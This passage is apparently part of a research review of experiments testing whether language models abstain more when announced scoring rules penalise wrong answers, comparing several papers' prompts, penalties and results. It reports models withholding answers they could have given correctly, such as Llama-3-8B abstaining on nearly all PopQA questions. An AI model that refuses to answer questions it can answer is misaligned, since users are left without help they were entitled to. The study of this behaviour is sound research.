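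### Splitting the task into separate calls

If the models can weigh odds but don't do so while answering hard questions, giving them one task at a time should help. Wu and colleagues did this with prompt chaining, which uses the output of one call to the model as part of the input to the next. In the first call, the model answers the question without being told about points. In the second, it gets the question and the letter it chose, and states its confidence. In the third, it gets the question, its answer, its confidence and the scoring rule, and chooses whether to submit the answer or refuse.

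They compared the chain with three single-call prompts. One mentioned no points and gave no option to refuse, one stated the points, and one listed all three steps for the model to carry out in a single reply. The table gives average scores for the six models. Since a correct answer earned 1 point in these conditions, the scores are points per question, and a model that refused everything would score 0.

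| Prompt | MMLU, λ = 8 | MedQA, λ = 8 | GPQA, λ = 8 | GPQA, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points mentioned | −0.412 | −0.619 | −3.661 | −1.593 |
| Points announced | −0.361 | −0.573 | −3.471 | −1.519 |
| Three steps in one reply | −0.389 | −0.600 | −3.434 | −1.670 |
| Three separate calls | 0.012 | −0.162 | −1.312 | −0.939 |

Telling models the points helped a little. Having them list the steps in one reply brought no consistent further gain, but splitting the steps into separate calls raised the average GPQA score at λ = 8 from −3.471 to −1.312. This is a large improvement, though refusing every question would have scored higher.

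The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt to check that the gain didn't depend on the wording. The averages on GPQA at λ = 8 ranged from −3.545 to −3.376 with the points announced and from −1.321 to −1.297 with the chain, so the difference between the two methods was far larger than the effect of rewording. Individual models could vary more, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three steps in one reply at λ = 4, scored between −2.154 and −1.016 depending on the version.

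A model that is losing points can raise its score by refusing at random, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Withholding a random 62% of the answers would also raise the average from −3.471 to about −1.312. GPT-4o mini seems to have gained partly in this way, since it became more cautious even where caution lowered its score. The chain raised its GPQA score from −4.273 to −0.969 at λ = 8, but lowered it from 0.323 to 0.140 at λ = 0.125, where every refusal is a mistake.

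However, random refusals can't explain all of the gains, because they only move a score towards zero. The chain raised GPT-4o's already positive MedQA score at λ = 8 from 0.159 to 0.475, which required GPT-4o to withhold more of its wrong answers while keeping most of its correct ones.

GPT-4o also responded sharply to the penalty on GPQA. With the chain, it scored −1.115 at λ = 4 but −0.054 at λ = 8, so doubling the penalty improved its result. It must have answered at least 28% of the questions wrongly at λ = 4, but can't have done so for much more than 7% at λ = 8. Many of its stated confidences probably lay between the two break-even values of 80% and 89%, where a correct calculation favors answering at λ = 4 and refusing at λ = 8. If so, it weighed the odds properly, and its worse result at λ = 4 came from a lack of skill in judging its chances of being right, which it overestimated.

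### A failure to combine skills

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the separate skills but don't reliably combine them in a single reply. A model that keeps answering as the penalty rises may therefore be able to choose whatever earns more points, but fail to make that calculation during an already demanding task. It may also be answering out of habit. If habit is the cause, the model should ignore the penalty whenever it is asked a question, whereas if the demands of the task are the cause, it should respond to the penalty once the task is simpler.

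The controls favor the second explanation over at least some versions of the first. A general habit of picking a lettered option can't be responsible, because the gambling prompt also had lettered options and the models often chose N. The text of a question also doesn't seem to be enough to block the calculation. The third call in the chain still included the question and its options, and at λ = 8 on GPQA an automatic classifier found expected-value calculations in 98% of GPT-4o's replies, compared with 2% when GPT-4o did all three steps in one reply.

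These controls don't rule out a narrower habit that the instruction to answer a question might trigger. The third call in the chain lacks that instruction because it asks only whether to submit an existing answer, and the gambling task lacks it too. Both controls therefore remove a possible trigger at the same time as they make the task easier.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, came closer to separating these changes, using twelve versions of four small open models. The prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct and the confidence the scoring rule required, so the models had no need to estimate anything. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the required confidence and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained no question. When it contained a real question and the model's own earlier answer, the average was only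 0.037. Supplying the probability did not fix the problem, which suggests that a question can interfere with the decision even when there is nothing left to estimate. (Some of the models also gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which makes the low score harder to interpret.)

Two larger models in Moon's study fit the idea of uncombined skills better, because they could apply a stated probability to a scoring rule but barely did so when deciding whether to answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question present, although on only 20 questions. When they had to rely on their own judgment, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

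### Does the chain show the model's own policy?

The chain shows what a model can do with substantial help. The researchers had the model settle on an answer before they told it the stakes, then had it estimate its confidence, and showed it that estimate when it made its choice. They also left its earlier reasoning out of the second call, because the confidence estimates were more accurate without it.

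GPT-4o still makes the final choice itself, because no program compares its confidence with the threshold. If it refuses at λ = 8 and answers at λ = 4, its own processing of the payoffs caused the difference. In that third call its caution depends on the stated consequences, as goal-directed caution should. The same process may not produce an "I don't know" in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked the model for its confidence and given the number back to it. The single-call results are the better guide to ordinary conversation, and they show much less sensitivity to consequences.

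Whether the single-call failure counts against a goal depends on what one means by goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure the separate skills first, predict how well the model would do if it used them fully, and calculate

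goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

In one task, models had to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but they took fewer measurements when estimating was the first step of a larger task.

The same formula gives a rough upper limit on goal-directedness in the GPQA results. Choosing at random among A, B, C, D and N at λ = 8 would score −4.6 on average. Models that fully used their abilities would score at least 0, since they could always refuse. With the points announced, the models averaged −3.471, so their goal-directedness was at most about 0.25. On this definition, they pursued the score weakly. Wu and colleagues instead describe the same behaviour as an inability to combine skills, which would be a limit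 on what the models can do. The disagreement is about whether combining skills is itself a skill, and the scores fit either view.

If combining skills is the difficulty, reasoning models might overcome it, because developers train them to work through a problem at length before replying. Wu and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA at the two high penalties. At λ = 8, announcing the points changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. The chain of separate calls raised them to −0.52 and −0.23. Longer reasoning had made both models better at the questions, but they still made little use of the penalty without the chain.

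With all three steps in one reply at λ = 4, o3-mini scored −2.74 and DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.72, almost exactly the −2.75 expected from blind guessing. Both had answered about 70% of the questions correctly without the steps. A fault in extracting or scoring the answers seems more likely than both models losing all their knowledge of science at one penalty level, so these scores are poor evidence about their decisions.

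It is not clear that the problem is gone in newer models. The 11 models tested in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) rarely abstained under announced penalties, and Wang and colleagues found that telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding did not make them flexible.

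## Error penalties that barely changed how often models abstained

Among the scoring rules that still rewarded correct answers, Wu and colleagues deducted at most 8 points for an error. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues used penalties of up to 100 points with newer models. At 100 points, a model has to be about 99% sure for an answer to be worth giving, so even slight doubt should make it abstain.

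They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek's V3.2, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. In the prompt, they addressed the model as a careful expert test-taker, stated the error penalty λ and let the model reply "ABSTAIN" for 0 points. They then asked for its best answer and a numeric confidence.

Abstention rates hardly moved on any of the three benchmarks as the error penalty λ rose to 100. Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions per penalty for Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, so they could have missed a shift of a few percentage points. But a model that weighed its chance of being wrong against the penalty would have gone from answering nearly all of Humanity's Last Exam to abstaining on most of it. The models' stated confidence also stayed flat, so they did not claim more certainty to justify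 answering when the penalty was higher.

The table gives averages for Humanity's Last Exam over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and a model that abstains on every question scores 0. The last column shows the score each model would have had if a simple program had decided whether to answer or abstain by comparing the model's stated confidence with the break-even confidence.

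| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Actual score | Score under the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
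| Gemma-3n | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.373 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

The confidence rule would have raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's score from −0.610 to −0.033. Wang and colleagues take gains like this as a sign that the models' confidence contained useful information that the models did not use in their decisions.

However, abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten models would have scored with the rule. GPT-5-nano gains the most, presumably because its confidence is so low that the rule would have made it abstain on almost every question. Most of the improvement therefore comes from abstaining more, and very little of it requires knowing which answers are right.

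The paper's summary that models "almost never abstain" also seems too strong for GPT-5-mini, which probably left at least a sixth of the questions unanswered. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the break-even confidence, which is at least 0.909 for these penalties. To score −0.537 without abstaining, GPT-5-mini would have had to answer at least 37% of the questions correctly. But its average accuracy as its least confident answers are successively removed is only 0.265, and its accuracy on all its answers should be no higher than that. Its abstention rate could still have been much the same at every penalty.

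### Did the models know they were likely to be wrong?

Wang and colleagues calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence, measuring the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. On Humanity's Last Exam, this error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Gemma-3n had an average confidence of 0.875 and an error of 0.846, so very few of its answers can have been right. Much of its loss came from overestimating its accuracy. Because this reflects a missing skill, it is little evidence of what Gemma-3n would have done with better estimates.

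Some answers were unjustified even by the models' own inflated confidence estimates. At λ = 100, a model that is 90% sure expects to lose 9.1 points by answering, so it should abstain. GPT-4.1-mini often answered when its confidence was below the threshold, but its normalized regret was only 0.059, so its confidence was usually not far below. If the model uses "90%" loosely to mean "fairly sure", it would be harsh to fault it for answering when the threshold is 99%.

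GPT-5-nano is a clearer case. Its average confidence was about 50%, and at that confidence, answering when λ = 10 has an expected loss of 4.5 points. Its normalized regret was 0.368, far too large to result from rounding.

The stated confidences were much more accurate on GPQA Diamond, so it is a fairer test of whether the models acted on them. These figures are again averages over penalties of 10 and above.

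| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Actual score | Score under the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.945 | 0.066 | 0.420 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.826 | 0.070 | 0.160 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.005 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

GPT-5-nano estimated its chance of being right at about two in three, which was fairly accurate, but it made the choice that this estimate called for on only 0.5% of the questions. Inaccurate estimates of its own reliability therefore cannot be the main reason. An overall error rate of one third would have been enough to make abstaining the better choice, even if the model couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

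GSM8K is mostly too easy to be informative. Even at penalties of 10 and above, the confidence rule would have raised no model's score by more than 0.019. But the results reveal a problem with the measure. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on the maths problems was 0.81, but it was right about 97% of the time. Only 2% of its decisions agreed with its stated confidence, yet it scored 0.005, slightly better than the 0.002 it would have scored by following the rule. Answering was a sensible policy for a model that reliable, so its decisions fitted its real ability better than its stated confidence did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a model may have a better internal estimate than the one it reports.

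The order of the reply could also matter. The prompt asks for the answer before the confidence, so a model that doesn't reason first may have already decided to answer before it states the confidence that was supposed to guide that decision. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and Qwen3-Next-Think reason at length before they reply. But when *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* collected confidence in a separate step, the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models tested. This is evidence against a general mismatch between the confidence models report and how they act.

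### "Use your confidence to decide"

Wang and colleagues then added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident enough, to avoid the penalty. Abstention, regret and policy consistency stayed close to their earlier values. The researchers conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer and that unclear instructions were not the problem.

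The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The extra sentences don't specify how confident a model must be to answer, so a model that reports 90% confidence could reasonably treat that as enough. At λ = 100 it isn't enough, but the model has to calculate that itself.

Both versions also ask the model to "provide your best answer". A model that treated this as its main instruction, and the scoring as background, would answer at every penalty because it was told to. Repeating the test without the phrase would have been an easy way to check for this.

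### Eleven models with an "I don't know" option

*Honesty over Accuracy*, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, describes a larger experiment with less information about each decision. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Llama 4 and Kimi K2, answered 1,319 GSM8K problems, 1,273 MedQA questions and 448 GPQA questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The multiple-choice questions had a fifth option, "I don't know", and the prompt told the model to maximise its expected reward. A control condition also offered "I don't know" but did not mention points.

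On MedQA the researchers counted no abstentions at all across 11 models and five conditions, which makes about 70,000 replies. The models were wrong on 6–36% of the questions, so at λ = 100 even the best of them lost about 5 points per question on average. (A count of exactly zero makes one wonder about a fault in reading the replies, but the GPQA prompts offered "I don't know" in the same way and some models did choose it there.)

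Abstention was also close to zero on GSM8K, but the models got 85–96% of these problems right, which is above the break-even confidence of 50% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 5. Overall accuracy alone was therefore enough to justify answering everything at both penalties. The same holds for the best model on MedQA at λ = 5, which would have averaged 0.64 points per question by doing so. The evidence against goal-directed caution comes from the results at λ = 25 and λ = 100, where answering everything lost points on average.

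GPQA was harder, with accuracies of 24–74%, and some models did abstain more often when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions in the control condition and 20.8% at λ = 100. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases, of about 70 and 40 questions, are real but much too small for models that were wrong so often. The paper reports the sweep under the heading "Penalty-Blind Abstention", which does not describe these two models well.

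Unlike Wang and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues did not ask models how confident they were. Their sweep therefore cannot show whether a model that answers everything at λ = 100 is ignoring the penalty or is almost certain of every answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues quote some of the models' reasoning. In one example, at λ = 5, DeepSeek-V3 had to find the current combined salary of Adrien and Lylah. The question gave Adrien's salary four years ago, which was 30% higher than Lylah's, and a 40% rise for Adrien. DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question gave no rise for Lylah, mentioned the possible loss of 5 points, and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but still answered 99,076.92. The researchers interpret this as the model recognising the risk and overriding its own judgment.

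The example is weaker than it looks, because the model may have been right to think that it had a good answer. The benchmark marks 99,076.92 as wrong, but that is the total if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural way to read the question. Adrien's $40,000 becomes $56,000, and Lylah's $30,769 becomes $43,077. Faulty or ambiguous questions matter most on easy benchmarks, where they can make up a large part of the few remaining errors, and mathematical skill doesn't help a model predict the answer key for such questions.

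In the contrasting example, at λ = 25, DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many kittens a family had. The family had adopted 7, one cat had three times that many, and another cat had 12, for a total of 40. The model reasoned that the wording might be ambiguous, listed the payoffs for a wrong answer, a right answer and "I don't know", and abstained. The stated consequences at least entered its reasoning here, but they led it to withhold an answer to an easy question.

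### Inability, habit or indifference

The two papers interpret similar results differently. Wang and colleagues write that current models "lack the strategic agency" to turn uncertainty into good decisions, which they describe as an inability, though they also mention a tendency to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues see an ingrained behaviour rather than a missing capability, one that prompts cannot override because training has rewarded any answer over none. An inability would call for teaching models to weigh odds, and an ingrained behaviour for changing what training rewards.

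Language models seem able to weigh odds at least somewhat, since even the 2024 models in the four-box gambling task almost always refused to play when playing lost points on average. A narrower inability, the failure to combine skills that Wu and colleagues proposed, could still explain what Wang and colleagues observed.

Prompts can sometimes override the habit of answering, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini about obscure facts and told it to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. The same model was among those that barely reacted to penalties in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, and a model may find it easier to recognise that it has never heard of a person than that its solution to a physics problem is flawed. Still, a one-sentence instruction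 made the model abstain much more often and a 100-point penalty did not, which suggests that the difficulty lies in using the penalty to decide whether to answer.

There is also little direct evidence that training on correct answers produced the habit. Mohamadi and colleagues report that reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among the least responsive to penalties. That fits their explanation, since developers train such models heavily on answers that a program can check. But these models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. Following one model through its training would be a stronger test.

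Moon made a similar comparison using four small open models whose developers had published versions from several training stages. The models became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 0.093, between the first stage, which trained them to imitate example answers, and the next, which trained them on preferences between outputs. Yet the scores for their decisions under an announced scoring rule improved in all four cases. Because the later stage used preferences instead of automatic checks, the result doesn't directly test the explanation that Mohamadi and colleagues propose.

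A third possibility is that the models treated the points as fictional. A model disposed to be useful to whoever is asking may put a real attempt at the question ahead of an imaginary score. It would then answer at every penalty and still be acting on consequences, though not the ones the researcher had in mind.

The gambling results count against the simplest version of this idea, because those points were equally imaginary and the models still played to keep them. But that task offered no other goal, since opening an empty box helps nobody. On a science question, giving a useful answer is a competing goal, and it may outweigh the score. Neither sweep tested this. A researcher could do so by keeping the science questions and varying who would be harmed by a wrong answer, or by giving the model evidence that only the score matters.

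I would expect obedience to matter as well as usefulness — both prompts with penalties ask for an answer in so many words.

In their sweep, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the model to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", and a model could easily give "provide an answer" more weight than the rest of the phrase.

The newest model in either sweep, Gemini-3-Flash, came out in December 2025, so neither result covers the flagship models of 2026. In later tests by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the required confidence rose, although they still lost points overall at the stricter settings.

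### Flat lines at the top of the scale

A model that answers nearly every question at every penalty has hardly any caution to explain. Its flat abstention rate may reflect a habit of answering, but it can't explain why the model sometimes says "I don't know." To find that out, a researcher has to take a model that abstains often and change what abstaining achieves.

In Moon's experiment, adding one line to the prompt made the models very cautious. The scoring rule gave *t* points for abstaining instead of penalising errors, so *t* was also the break-even confidence, above which answering would score better on average than abstaining. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to raising the error penalty λ from 1 to 9. At *t* = 0.75, the twelve model versions abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average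 rose to 91%.

With the line in place, the threshold still made almost no difference. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. The weak response to the threshold therefore isn't limited to models that answer everything.

Moon also checked for inconsistencies on individual questions, which requires no measure of confidence. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure has no reason to answer it when it needs to be 90% sure, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, the models made this reversal on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40%. Random variation may explain some of the reversals, and a stricter threshold could conceivably change how sure a model is.

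With the extra line, such reversals were rare, and a goal-directed explanation is possible again. The final version of OLMo 3, an open model, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at *t* = 0.5. If it estimated its chance of being right at below 50% on all of those, abstaining was correct at that threshold and at every higher one, so we would not expect its abstention rate to change. The rate would also stay the same for a model that was certain of every answer and never abstained.

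Such a model would have to be badly underconfident. Moon asked the models in a separate conversation whether their own answers were correct, and adjusted the probabilities to match how often those answers were right. A rule based on these estimates would have answered 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5, and 71% of those answers would have been correct. The models answered only 7%, even though they had information that could have supported many more answers.

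The wording of the extra line seems more likely to have caused the caution than any calculation of points. Adding the line raised average abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

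## Announced scoring rules that did change how often models abstained

In some experiments, models abstained more when the scoring rule heavily penalized errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports one such experiment. It compared a closed rubric, where the model sees only the question, with an open rubric, where the prompt also states how the answer will be scored.

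### Four frontier models and an open rubric

The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about. An open rubric also specifies how confident the model should be before answering, which this description leaves out.

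The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists the four models as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 questions under error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to required confidences of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Models did not see the penalty in the closed-rubric condition, so the researchers collected those answers only once and rescored them at each penalty.

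All four models abstained more as the required confidence rose. With 4,326 questions per condition, chance would rarely change an abstention rate by more than about 2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues used 128 questions per penalty on two of their benchmarks, where chance could change the rate by up to 12 points.

The models still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, although the rubric required 75% confidence for each. At a penalty of 9, it was right on fewer than 90%.

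A model that judged its chances accurately and followed the rubric would not lose points on average. The scores fit two explanations for the losses. The models may have been overconfident, trying to follow the rubric but unable to judge their chances accurately. They may also have responded weakly to the rubric, answering questions even when their own stated confidence was below the required level.

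The code also includes a program that runs each question through the model twice and substitutes "I don't know" when the two answers disagree. This may well prevent errors, but the abstentions come from the program rather than the model's judgment, so they are not evidence about what the model is trying to do.

### A cautious model that can afford to guess

Unlike most models in the flat penalty sweeps, GPT-5-mini abstains often enough to test whether a stated scoring rule can make a model less cautious. In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, where it appears as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it abstained on 52% of the questions and answered 22% correctly, compared with 24% for the older o4-mini. According to the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini in accuracy once the prompt states the scoring rule.

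The older figures help explain this reversal. Since o4-mini already answered 99% of the questions, guessing on the rest could raise its accuracy by at most about one percentage point, to 25%. GPT-5-mini could exceed 25% by correctly guessing about 6% of the questions it had left unanswered, if its other answers stayed the same.

A fixed habit triggered by features of the questions would not produce this result, because the questions are the same with and without the rubric. If a model stops being cautious when errors are no longer penalized, its caution must depend on something the rubric changed, much as a rat's lever pressing can depend on the value of the pellets.

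GPT-5-mini could overtake o4-mini in accuracy while still abstaining on a third of the questions, provided it got about one in five of its new answers right. Its abstention rate under a zero penalty would be a better measure than accuracy of how much of its caution stopped, because any abstention that remained would need another explanation.

An explicit instruction to guess weakens the evidence that a model is pursuing a goal. The code guide describes the experimental conditions as "different abstention instructions", and a required confidence of zero is in effect an instruction to answer everything. A model could obey that instruction without working out that guessing can raise its score but not lower it when wrong answers have no penalty. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed habit, but a conditional habit or plain obedience could still explain it. A prompt that stated only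 the points would be a better test, because the model would have to infer that it should guess.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues rewarded abstention and penalised errors. Most of their experiments used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions built from the public database Wikidata, many of them about obscure subjects. Their main scheme gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so the break-even confidence is 0.7.

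The prompt had three versions, each adding to the one before. The simplest listed the points for right and wrong answers but not for "I don't know". The second added the 0.4 points for abstaining. The full version, called I-CALM, also included five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In all three versions, the model was asked to state its confidence.

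GPT-5 mini abstained on 15% of the questions with the simplest version, 31% with the reward for abstaining and 44% with the full version. Adding one clause stating the reward for "I don't know" therefore about doubled its abstention rate. The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions, and in all 15 combinations the model withheld a larger share of its errors when the reward was added.

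A model that calculates its expected score should respond to the size of the reward as well as its presence. The next table shows how often two models abstained under different payoffs, without the five principles. A correct answer always earned 1 point. Where the prompt did not say what abstaining earned, the break-even confidence is calculated as if it earned 0.

| Points if wrong | Points for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | GPT-5 mini abstained | GPT-4o mini abstained |
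|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0 | 12% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 24% | 35% |
| −1 | not stated | 0.5 | 15% | 32% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 27% | 37% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 31% | 38% |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 31% | 38% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26% | 39% |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 32% | 38% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 39% |

When errors cost a point, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 moved the break-even confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, but GPT-5 mini's abstention rate rose by only 4 percentage points. Introducing the smallest reward had raised it by 16 percentage points. GPT-4o mini responded even less to the size of the reward. It abstained on 30–32% of questions when the prompt mentioned no reward and 35–39% when it mentioned one, with no clear trend as the reward increased.

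GPT-5 mini also abstained more under one scheme that gave it less reason to. With a reward of 0.2 for abstaining and no penalty for wrong answers, answering was worthwhile at any confidence above 20%, and the model abstained on 23% of the questions. With a penalty of 1 and no stated reward, answering was worthwhile only above 50% confidence if "I don't know" scored zero, but the model abstained on just 15%. The unstated reward can't easily explain this, because the model would have had to assume that "I don't know" lost more than 0.6 points for its break-even confidence to fall below 20%.

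The models seem to be following a conditional habit more than making a calculation. Mentioning a reward for "I don't know" produces most of the change in how often they abstain, and the numbers in the scoring rule have only a small effect.

The top row of the table is also a devaluation test, because errors lose no points and the prompt offers no reward for abstaining. GPT-5 mini still abstained on about 1,700 questions, and GPT-4o mini on about 4,300. But the prompt also told the models to say "I don't know" first if they truly didn't know, so they may have abstained to follow that instruction. The open-rubric experiment has the opposite problem, because its required confidence of zero pushes a model towards answering, so neither prompt isolates the effect of removing the penalty for errors.

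### Penalties and rewards of extreme size

Zong and colleagues also multiplied one payoff at a time by 100, starting from the scheme of 1, −1 and 0.4 points. The abstention rates below are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld and the error rate among the answers it gave.

| Change to the scheme | Break-even confidence | GPT-5 mini abstained |
|---|---|---|
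| None | 0.70 | about 31% |
| A correct answer earns 100 | 0.01 | about 25% |
| A wrong answer loses 100 | 0.99 | about 31% |
| "I don't know" earns 40 | above 1 | about 57% |

The penalty of 100 points made no visible difference to abstention. GPT-5 mini was right on only about 57% of the questions it answered under this penalty, so answering lost it far more points than it gained. Yet its abstention rate did change when the reward for abstaining rose to 40. How often it abstains seems to depend on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the reward for a correct answer, and only slightly on the penalty for an error.

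Even with the 40-point reward for "I don't know", the model fell well short of the best policy. A correct answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained on every question, even when it was certain of the answer. It still answered about 43% of them. Misjudging its own knowledge cannot explain this, because the best choice did not depend on what it knew.

Honesty might explain some of this, because the prompt reserved "I don't know" for cases where the model truly didn't know. A model that knew the answer could get the 40 points only by lying. GPT-5 mini's answers partly fit this explanation, since it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right and withheld 78% of those it would get wrong. Honesty less convincingly explains why the model ignored the 100-point penalty, because so many of the answers it kept giving were wrong.

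The full prompt, which added the principles, improved GPT-5 mini's decisions. Under the main scheme, the model averaged about 0.34 points per question, while answering everything would have earned about −0.10. It would still have scored higher, at 0.40, by saying "I don't know" every time. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment also improved but would have scored higher by never answering.

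### What the forced guess adds

An abstention normally hides the answer that the model would have given. If a model replies "I don't know" when asked for a novelist's birthplace, it might lack the information, or it might have the right town but too little confidence to give it. More training on facts might help in the first case, while the second calls for a change in when the model answers.

Zong and colleagues required a best guess after every "I don't know" to distinguish abstentions that withheld a correct answer from those that prevented an error. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on about 6,220 of the 14,267 questions. About 1,230 of its guesses on those questions were right, so roughly a fifth of its abstentions withheld a correct answer. The other abstentions, about 4,990, prevented errors.

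Without the guesses, one could see only that the model was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, compared with 47% when the prompt asked for an answer without mentioning abstention. Those figures don't show how many correct answers the model gave up by abstaining. A model could reach a similar error rate by giving only a few answers it was sure of and withholding thousands of other correct ones.

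Forced guesses are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. A model that does not know where a footballer was born may still name the right country by luck, and a model that has already said "I don't know" might put little effort into its guess and miss a question it could have answered. Low effort seems to be a small problem here. GPT-5 mini's final answers, including the forced guesses, were wrong on about 55% of the questions under the full prompt and about 54% when the prompt did not mention abstention. If the model had been careless with its guesses, the error rate should have risen more as it abstained more.

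The forced guess measures how well a model chooses which answers to withhold, but not why it withholds them. A model that habitually abstains when it sees unfamiliar names could also withhold mostly wrong answers, because models know less about obscure subjects. Only the comparison between payoffs provides evidence about whether the model's caution depends on the consequences of being cautious.

### Permission without points

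When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 29%, far lower than under any of the announced payoffs. With the same prompt, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered only about 30 of the 14,267 PopQA questions (0.2%).

Llama's caution had little to do with what it knew. When the prompt only asked for an answer, Llama answered 96% of the questions and got 32% of those right. Adding a sentence that allowed it to abstain therefore made it withhold thousands of correct answers. Llama seems unlikely to have been weighing consequences, since the prompt mentioned none, and a model worried about misleading the user would still have had good reason to answer the questions it knew well. With the full I-CALM prompt, which added payoffs, principles and a request for confidence, Llama answered 45% of the questions.

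GPT-5 mini was more selective, but it also withheld many correct answers. Under plain permission, more than a third of the answers it withheld would have been right. These made up about 26% of all questions, compared with 9% under the full prompt.

Removing parts of the full prompt one at a time helps to show what made the difference.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Abstained | Wrong among answers given | Abstention informedness |
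|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 44% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the payoffs | 24% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the request for confidence | 75% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 32% | 42% | 0.38 |

In this comparison, the request for confidence mattered more than the payoffs, although Zong and colleagues describe the reward for abstaining as the strongest influence on selective answering. Removing the request changed the abstention rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 20 for removing the payoffs. It also did more to worsen the model's choice of which answers to withhold.

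Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not change how any answer is scored. The request may help the model judge its chances of being right, in which case the prompt supplied a skill the model lacked. Or the model may express doubt by giving a low number instead of saying "I don't know". A model that aimed only to maximize its score would gain nothing by doing this, since a wrong answer loses a point whatever the stated confidence.

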